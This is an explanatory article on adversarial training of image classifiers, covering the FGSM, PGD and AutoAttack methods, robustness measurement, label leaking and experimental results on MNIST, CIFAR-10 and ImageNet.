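# Adversarial training with FGSM and PGD examples: robustness gained, costs, and label leaking

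## Adversarial examples, the attacks used in training, and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. At each training step, a program alters some or all of the inputs to raise the model's error, and the model learns to give the correct answer on them. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, partly because the size of a change to an image is easy to measure, and partly because a person can check that the picture still shows the same thing.

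A classifier takes an input x and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. A loss function scores how bad that output is, given the true class y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and shifts the weights so that the loss falls. The same procedure, backpropagation, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient, written ∇ₓL(x, y), holds one number per pixel: the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker leaves the weights alone and shifts the pixels so that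 the loss rises.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, and intended to make a model answer wrongly. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that none of its methods guarantees a mistake, but it calls every image they produce adversarial.

### What the attacker knows

Adversarial training is a defence against evasion attacks, which alter the input of a trained model. Poisoning attacks instead tamper with the training process, for instance by planting bad examples in the training data. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had shown by 2004 that linear spam filters could be evaded, and in 2013 two groups independently found that following gradients is an effective way to produce adversarial examples, for neural networks as well as for simpler models.

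Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients directly. Few real attackers have this access, but the case is studied mainly because, as NIST explains, it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can estimate gradients from many slightly different queries. If they include only the chosen class, the attacker has to search for where that class changes. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries.

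An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without querying the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the resulting images to the target. This works because separately trained networks tend to make mistakes on the same adversarial examples.

### The limit on the pixel change

Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The experiments therefore cap the change. If δ is the difference between the attacked image and the original, the usual rule is

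‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The quantity on the left is the l-infinity norm, or max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value (in a colour image, to any one of a pixel's three colour values). The attacker may change every pixel, but no value by more than ε. This limit roughly stands in for the requirement that the changes would not mislead a person.

Two scales for ε are in use, and they are easy to confuse. Standard image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many programs divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An ε of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.03, on the second.

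Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and most experiments use its thousand-class subset from an annual competition.

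Customary attack sizes differ between datasets. On MNIST, ε is often 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify large changes on MNIST by pointing out that each pixel encodes roughly "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits easily. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 on the 0-to-255 scale for ImageNet photographs, because people see changes up to that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

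### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes one input gradient and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Each pixel moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The formula comes from approximating the loss as a linear function of the pixels. If gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i and δᵢ is the change to that pixel, the loss rises by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ. Since no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the attacker maximizes this sum by setting each δᵢ to ε times the sign of gᵢ, which raises the loss by about ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|.

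That sum is why changes too small to see can have large effects. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the gradient had an average magnitude of 0.05 per value, an attack of 8/255 would raise the loss by about 4.8 in this approximation, enough to cut the probability of the true class by a factor of more than 100. Random noise of the same size has little effect on the loss because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel.

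FGSM uses the true label y. The least-likely-class step does without it. The attacker looks up the class that the network finds least probable for the clean image, y_LL, and moves towards it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL)).

The sign is negative because lowering the loss for a class raises its probability. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) prefer this variant for training, partly because an attack that uses the true label can leave a trace of that label in the image. They named this effect label leaking.

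Both formulas trust the straight-line approximation across the whole distance ε. Iterated FGSM, also called the basic iterative method, takes smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

The Clip operation moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8.

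Projected gradient descent (PGD) is, in this literature, nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the allowed range:

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε],
xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

Π stands for projection, which moves a point to the nearest allowed one, and under the max-norm limit this means clipping each coordinate to its allowed range. Because the start is random, the attacker can run the attack several times from different points and keep the most damaging result. On an MNIST network trained to resist PGD, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from a single start and 90.4% against 40 steps from 20 starts.

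### One example by hand

Take an "image" of three pixels with values (100, 150, 200) and an attack size of ε = 8. Suppose that the loss depends on the changes a, b and c to the three pixels as follows:

L = 2 + 0.02a − 0.01(b + 3)² + 0.01c.

The loss rises steadily as the outer two pixels get brighter. For the middle pixel, the loss peaks when the change b is −3 and falls on either side. The gradient is (0.02, −0.02(b + 3), 0.01). At the clean image, where b = 0, it equals (0.02, −0.06, 0.01), with signs (+, −, +).

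FGSM moves every pixel by 8 in those directions, giving (108, 142, 208). Iterated FGSM with two steps of size 5 first reaches (105, 145, 205). There b is −5, past the peak, so the middle entry of the gradient has changed sign and the gradient is now (0.02, 0.04, 0.01). The second step therefore adds 5 to every pixel, giving (110, 150, 210). The first and third pixels have now moved by 10, so clipping brings them back to 108 and 208.

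| Point | Pixel values | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (100, 150, 200) | 1.91 |
| FGSM, one step of 8 | (108, 142, 208) | 1.99 |
| Iterated FGSM after one step of 5 | (105, 145, 205) | 2.11 |
| Iterated FGSM after two steps of 5, clipped | (108, 150, 208) | 2.15 |

FGSM overshot the peak in the middle pixel, which lost most of the gain from the other two. The two shorter steps reached a higher loss under the same limit, though the middle pixel ended up back at its original value. Ten steps of size 1 would end at (108, 147, 208), where the loss is 2.24, the highest value within the limit. If the loss were linear in every pixel, FGSM would have found the best point and the extra gradients would be unnecessary.

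### The training loop

Adversarial training puts one of these attacks inside the ordinary training procedure:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their true labels.
2. Attack the images, using the network's current weights.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, with the true labels unchanged.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

The attack has to run again for every batch because training keeps changing the weights. Images that fooled the network earlier may no longer fool it, and the network may have new weaknesses. Versions of adversarial training differ in the attack, the value of ε, and whether a batch also contains clean images. Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the attack maximises the loss over the allowed changes to an image and training minimises that maximum loss over the weights.

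### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0% at ε = 8/255.

Robust accuracy can be interpreted only alongside the attack used and its size. Mądry and colleagues tested a single CIFAR-10 network, with 87.3% clean accuracy, against several attacks at ε = 8. It scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. On 7-step PGD images transferred from other networks, it scored 64.2% when the source was a separately trained copy and 86.0% when the source was a copy with ordinary training. Someone who ran only the last test would have concluded that the attack had almost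 no effect. The defender wants to know the share of images that no change within the limit can cause the network to misclassify. Any one attack gives only an upper bound on that share, since a better attack may succeed where it failed.

The attack size, ε, matters just as much. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues make this point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That figure came from testing with FGSM alone, which is a weak attack. Many papers now plot robust accuracy over a range of ε, which makes it harder to report only a favourable value.

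Even naming the attack may not be enough, because implementations of the same attack can differ in strength. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attack implementations on a scale where 100% means matching the best result from any attack they tested, at every perturbation size. APGD, a strong attack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

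### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to take such choices out of the tester's hands. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a form of PGD that begins with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls.
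- APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes up to 5,000 random trial changes and uses no gradients.

The second loss addresses a specific failure. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of the true class is so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. A defence can bring this about merely by multiplying the network's raw class scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers. Croce and Hein therefore use the difference of logits ratio,

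DLR = −(z_y − max z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the raw score of the true class, max z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Any such constant cancels out of the fraction. (AutoAttack uses a version adapted to a chosen wrong class.) On one published CIFAR-10 defence the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% of the images correctly classified, and the attack with the new loss left none.

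AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. AutoAttack soon became the usual way to measure robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the main benchmark's standard tool.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, and that seems the right way to read its scores. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) invite outside researchers to attack the models on the leaderboard with methods designed for each defence, and some scores have fallen as a result. One network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added images transferred from the model it was built on. Another network, with an unusual activation function, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%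 after little more than 30 restarts of Square Attack.

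## Training on FGSM examples: the first experiment, on handwritten digits

In 2013 a group that included Goodfellow and Szegedy reported that training a neural network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images somewhat reduced overfitting. They found the adversarial images with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. They had to solve a separate optimisation problem for every image, which took many passes through the network. If one attack takes 100 gradients, attacking the 60,000 MNIST training images once takes six million, and every further pass through the data takes another six million. Because the method needed so much computation, researchers could not experiment much, and nobody showed on a leading benchmark that it improved on dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off a random subset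 of units at each training step.

FGSM needs one gradient per image. With it, Goodfellow and colleagues could afford fresh adversarial examples for every batch.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues developed FGSM from their theory that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Take a single linear unit, which computes a score wᵀx from its weights w and its input x. Its gradient with respect to the input is simply w, so the linear estimate behind FGSM is exact here, and the worst change, δ = ε · sign(w), raises the score by

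wᵀδ = ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m the average magnitude of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n.

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.05 and ε is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. The attack then shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If the unit uses the logistic function to turn scores into probabilities, lowering a clean score of 4 to −5.8 reduces the probability from 98.2% to 0.3%. With only ten pixels, the shift would be 0.125. If each of the 784 pixels instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the typical shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, 28 times smaller than the worst case.

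Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear models to work on deep networks too, and it did. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a maxout network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images.

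Two further results fit the theory. RBF networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point, misclassified 55.4% of attacked images, but their average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. According to the theory, adversarial examples transfer between models because different models learn roughly the same linear function. When the maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

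The part of the argument about dimension is weaker. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the clean score wᵀx can also grow with the number of pixels, in which case the attack's effect does not grow relative to the score. They trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at the original size and at 200 × 200, which has more than 50 times as many pixels. At both sizes, causing 99% error took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel. They also constructed two classes of image with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attack could change its answer only by shifting the right half past grey towards the opposite colour, which a person would see as a real change.

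So a linear model is fragile when ε‖w‖₁ is large relative to the clean score, and a large number of pixels does not guarantee that by itself. Training can influence this ratio.

### Adversarial logistic regression

Logistic regression shows exactly how. The model is a single linear unit with score s = wᵀx + b, the label y is +1 or −1, and the probability of the label +1 is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The cross-entropy loss can then be written as

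L = ζ(−ys), with ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

The product ys is the margin: it is positive when the model is right, and the loss falls as it grows. The input gradient is a positive number times −yw, so FGSM changes the image by −εy · sign(w). This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, whatever the image. No allowed change can lower it further, so FGSM is the worst possible attack here, and the adversarial loss has a formula that needs no attack at all:

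L_adv = ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b)).

(Goodfellow and colleagues wrote y outside the whole bracket, which turns the penalty into a reward when y = −1. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use the correct form.)

This resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss in order to keep weights small. The difference is where the penalty sits. Weight decay pushes ‖w‖₁ down with the constant strength λ. In adversarial logistic regression the penalty is inside ζ, and the push from one image has strength

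ε · σ(ε‖w‖₁ − ys).

At ε = 0.25, this is 0.125 for an image that the attack moves exactly onto the decision boundary, and 0.0017 for an image whose margin is still 5 after the attack. So the penalty fades once the model classifies attacked images confidently. If the model is too simple to reach that point, the penalty persists, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then makes underfitting worse.

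With more than two classes, weight decay also overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because each class has its own weights and usually no single change to the image is the worst one for all of them. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 decay to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and training got stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but brought no benefit. Adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25, a hundred times the coefficient that was too large for weight decay.

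The penalty still affects the weights as it fades. As an image's margin grows, the penalty and the image's pull on the weights towards a better fit shrink by the same factor, so the balance between them doesn't change. Feng and Paudice proved that if a linear model can separate the data even after the worst allowed attack, gradient descent with any constant step size gradually turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin after the attack. This direction depends on ε. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) had already shown that adversarial training changes the direction however small the perturbation is.

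One of Feng and Paudice's examples has two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with the label +1, and an ε of 0.25. Ordinary training without a constant term b would tend towards weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Adversarial training tends towards a weight of zero on the second value, because the attacker can reduce that value to zero in the first input.

### The MNIST experiment

A linear model can shrink its weights, but it cannot be flat around every training image and still give different answers to different images. A network with a hidden layer can, if the layer is large enough. Whether training finds such a network is a separate matter, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with a maxout network that they also trained with dropout. They minimised the average of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

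L_mixed = 0.5 · L(x, y) + 0.5 · L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y),

with ε = 0.25. The equal weighting was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not explore others.

The controls were networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the FGSM perturbations. One control randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel, and the other added a value drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25.

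| Training | Error on FGSM examples, ε = 0.25 | Average confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise, ±0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise, uniform | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The controls matter because training on any kind of altered image might have helped. Training on noise hardly helped, and in many cases adding noise to an image lowers the loss. Noisy training images almost never contain the coordinated change that FGSM makes.

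The 17.9% error rate was still about twenty times the network's error rate on clean digits, and the network remained confident when it was wrong, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have caught few attacks. Label leaking explains little of the improvement, since Kurakin and colleagues later counted only 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images. Puzzlingly, FGSM examples computed on an ordinarily trained network caused slightly more errors (19.6%) than those computed on the adversarially trained network itself.

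Goodfellow and colleagues were at least as interested in clean accuracy, and presented adversarial training as a regulariser, a technique that reduces overfitting. In a network with 240 units per layer, it reduced clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. That is a small difference on which to base a claim. The network still made errors on adversarial versions of its own training images, which suggested that it was too small for the task, so the researchers enlarged it to 1,600 units per layer.

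Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With it, four training runs ended at 0.77% and a fifth at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. This is better evidence because the gap is wider and the five runs agree closely. The average was also the best published result for methods that ignore the positions of the pixels, though it was not statistically distinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

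The researchers also changed how they decided when to stop training. They used the error on attacked validation images, because it was still changing after the error on clean ones had levelled off.

They also tried perturbing the hidden layers instead of the image. Units with no upper limit on their output then produced very large values, which made a perturbation of fixed size negligible. Perturbing the image usually worked better.

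### Local linearity and the missing multi-step test

Goodfellow and colleagues did not run a multi-step attack on the trained network. Iterated FGSM did not appear until 2016, but the slow L-BFGS attack was available, and using it on some test images would have taken far less computation than using it throughout training. Leaving it out would not matter if the network were exactly linear over the distance ε. Otherwise, 17.9% is only a lower bound on the error that an attacker could cause.

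Theory supports the linear explanation for networks with random weights. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that the gradient of a two-layer network with random weights barely changes over distances that are short compared with the length of the input vector. Because the output is moderate in size and the gradient is not small, one short step along the gradient is enough to flip the output's sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to networks with more layers. Neither result covers trained networks.

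A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions and acts as a different linear function in each. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one region into the next. They applied it to trained networks, using the line between a test image and an FGSM version that the network misclassified. If the linear explanation held in its strictest form, the whole line would lie in one region.

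The line from the clean image to the FGSM example crossed many linear regions. The FGSM direction also crossed more regions per unit of distance than a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10 for ordinarily trained networks. These crossings might not matter if the gradient were nearly the same in each region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was over 250%. They concluded that their results falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

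That criticism seems right for the claim that a network is close to linear across the whole of an FGSM step. It is less damaging to FGSM as an attack, which only needs the loss to rise by the end of the step, even if the linear estimate of the rise is inaccurate. A gradient with hundreds or thousands of entries can also change a great deal while the slope along one line stays positive.

Another finding fits less well with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. On CIFAR-10, a path along the FGSM direction crossed about 1.5 times as many linear regions in an ordinarily trained network as in a PGD-trained one, so the more robust network was more linear. On MNIST, the path crossed slightly more regions in the PGD-trained network. In networks trained with DiffAI, which aims for provable robustness, it crossed about a third as many regions as in ordinary networks on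 both datasets.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that researchers still have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They object that the linear explanation struggles to explain why iterated attacks work better than FGSM. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives linearity a smaller role. It argues that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but that how a network packs its features together determines which directions are sensitive.

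## Training on single-step examples at ImageNet scale

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used ImageNet to test two questions the MNIST experiment had left open: whether adversarial training works on photographs, and whether a network trained on single-step examples can withstand a multi-step attack. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network, whose layers slide small learned filters across the image. Fifty machines trained it together, each with its own batch of 32 images, for about 150,000 updates. That comes to about 240 million images, or nearly 190 passes through the 1.28 million training photographs.

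Attacking half the images with a single step multiplies training compute by roughly 1.5. Iterated FGSM takes 20 steps at ε = 16 (on the 0-to-255 scale, as throughout this section), so using it instead would have multiplied training compute by about 11.

### Mixed batches and the weighted loss

For each batch of 32, the program attacked 16 images with the least-likely-class step, at a random ε of up to 16, and put the attacked versions in place of the originals. The other 16 stayed clean. (On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues had kept every clean image alongside its attacked version.) The loss gave attacked images less weight than clean ones:

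L_batch = [ Σ_clean L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · Σ_attacked L(x′ᵢ, yᵢ) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ],

where m = 32 is the batch size, k = 16 the number of attacked images and λ = 0.3 the weight of each. The denominator is 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8, so the attacked images make up 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight. If the average loss were 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, the batch loss would be 1.46, compared with 2 under equal weighting.

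Kurakin and colleagues also varied the number of attacked images, and measured accuracy under the same single-step attack that they used in training:

| Attacked images per batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Including four adversarial images per batch produced most of the gain in robustness without lowering clean accuracy, even though those images would carry only about 4% of the weight in the loss at λ = 0.3. Including more than 16 lowered clean accuracy and hardly improved accuracy on adversarial images.

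### Why clean and attacked images shared a batch

Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which makes large networks easier to train. During training, a normalisation layer takes each feature, subtracts its average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. At test time, the layer uses running averages from training instead, so that the output for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

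Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put clean and attacked images in the same batch, but did not explain why. The likely reason is that with separate batches, the network would learn to classify clean and attacked images normalised with different statistics. At test time it would have to handle both with a single set of stored averages that fits neither.

Sharing normalisation layers between clean and attacked images can also reduce robustness. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152, another large convolutional network, on 30-step PGD examples at ε = 16. Attacked images produced features with larger means and variances than clean images did, so the statistics of a mixed batch describe neither kind well. Under 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a random wrong class, a network trained on mixed batches kept 20.9% accuracy, and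 one trained on attacked images alone kept 39.2%. A network trained on both kinds, with separate normalisation layers for each, kept 38.3% when tested with the layers for attacked images. At ε = 8, networks with shared layers were also robust.

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that separate batch normalization layers for clean and attacked images create a difficulty at test time, when nothing indicates which kind an image is. In Xie and Yuille's experiment, accuracy on clean images was 79.3% with the layers for clean images and 64.4% with the layers for attacked images.

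### Results under single-step and iterated attacks

The table gives the accuracy of both networks under three attacks.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class step | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Least-likely-class step | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated least-likely-class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
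| Iterated least-likely-class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against the single-step attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. Training on random noise again did not help. After 90,000 updates, networks trained on two kinds of noise scored 31.8% and 32.7% under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for a network with ordinary training. Training on steps towards a random class worked as well as training on steps towards the least likely class. Training on FGSM examples gave misleadingly high scores because of label leaking.

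The protection nearly vanished under the iterated least-likely-class attack. At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified about 74% of the 50,000 validation images correctly after one large step, but only 1.5% after twenty small ones. The ordinary network's accuracy after the same iterated attack was 0.7%. Even at ε = 2, where the iterated attack has only two or three steps, it reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 29.1%, compared with 73.5% after a single step. Under iterated FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every ε tested.

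The adversarially trained network's accuracy on single-step examples stayed almost level as ε rose from 2 to 16. In hindsight, this was a warning that the single-step attack made poor use of the larger ε. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16 can also make any change allowed at ε = 2, so a good attack should do more damage as ε grows.

### Why clean accuracy fell here and rose on MNIST

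Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser on both MNIST and ImageNet. A network's test error is its training error plus the gap between the two. Regularisation narrows the gap but tends to raise the training error. On a small dataset like MNIST, the gap is the main problem, so regularisation lowers the test error. On ImageNet, the best networks of the time still made many mistakes on their own training images, so regularisation could raise the training error by more than it narrowed the gap.

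The paper's own experiments give some reason to doubt that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by adding too much regularisation. Inception v3 already used several regularisers, including dropout and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. If the combined regularisation had been too strong, removing dropout or label smoothing should have raised clean accuracy. Instead, disabling either or both lowered it by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points.

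In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) proposed that mixed normalisation statistics were a key factor in the loss of clean accuracy. They trained ResNet-152 on clean images together with 5-step PGD examples at ε = 4. With shared normalisation layers, clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.0%. With separate layers for clean and adversarial images, it rose to 79.8% when the clean-image layers were used at test time. Both networks trained on the same kind of adversarial examples, so regularisation alone cannot easily explain the difference.

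Network design and attack size also matter. With shared layers and the same small attack, EfficientNet-B7, a stronger network, improved from 84.5% to 85.1%. Xie and colleagues attributed the contrast with the 2016 result to their stronger network and smaller ε. This is also consistent with the regulariser account, since a network with more capacity has more overfitting to correct. But ResNet-200, the largest ResNet they tried, still lost 1.4 points with shared layers.

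### Training on iterated examples

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples. They reported that training took a lot of computation, the network did not become robust, and accuracy on clean images fell significantly. They gave no figures, but suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

Two years later, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) also trained Inception v3 on a mix of clean and adversarial images, but made the adversarial ones with PGD. Training took about six days on 50 GPUs. Under the most damaging of several attacks, with up to 10 steps and ε up to 16, the network kept 3.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 network. Adding a loss term that pushes the network towards similar raw class scores for an image and its attacked version raised this to 27.9%, but the gain disappeared under longer attacks. A ResNet-101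 that Xie and Yuille trained with the published settings kept 38.1% accuracy against 10 steps of PGD and 2.1% against 2,000.

Multi-step training eventually worked at this scale. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained only on adversarial images, each made with 30 PGD steps. After about 52 hours of training on 128 GPUs, their ResNet-152 had 52.5% accuracy under a 10-step attack at ε = 16, again aimed at a random wrong class.

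Mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch may have been part of the problem in 2016. When Xie and Yuille cut the number of attack steps used in training from 30 to 5, a ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial images kept 35.9% accuracy under their 2,000-step attack. A ResNet-152 trained on mixed batches with shared normalisation kept almost none. The comparison is indirect, because the network and the training attack both differ from those of 2016, but it suggests that scale was not the only obstacle.

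### Network size

Kurakin and colleagues studied network size separately from design by multiplying the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3 by factors between 0.5 and 2. Larger networks had higher clean accuracy, so the researchers measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. With ordinary training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate size. With adversarial training, the ratio for single-step attacks kept rising with size and approached 1 at twice the normal width. For iterated attacks, it mostly rose with size but never came near 1.

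Adding two blocks of layers also helped a little, raising accuracy under the single-step attack at ε = 2 from 73.5% to 75.4% and reducing the loss of clean accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 percentage points.

Later work found that larger models are also more robust to multi-step attacks when the training is effective against them. When Xie and Yuille increased the depth of a PGD-trained ResNet from 152 to 338 layers, robust accuracy rose by 2.4 points. The same change raised the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network by only 0.5 points. The amount of training data can limit the gain. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues tested a newer type of network. In one comparison, moving from their second-largest to their largest model added 0.2 points of robust accuracy with the standard ImageNet training set and 2.2 points when they added a dataset about ten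 times as large.

### Transfer between networks

Kurakin and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer between four networks with ordinary training: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images on one network, kept the altered images that changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and counted how many of these another network also misclassified.

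| Attack at ε = 16 | Error on the network attacked | Transfer rate to the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% |
| Iterated FGSM | 73–79% | 30–46% |
| Iterated least-likely-class | 99–100% | 9–15% |

Attacks that caused more errors in the network they targeted transferred less well to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit, exploiting details of one network's weights that other networks do not share.

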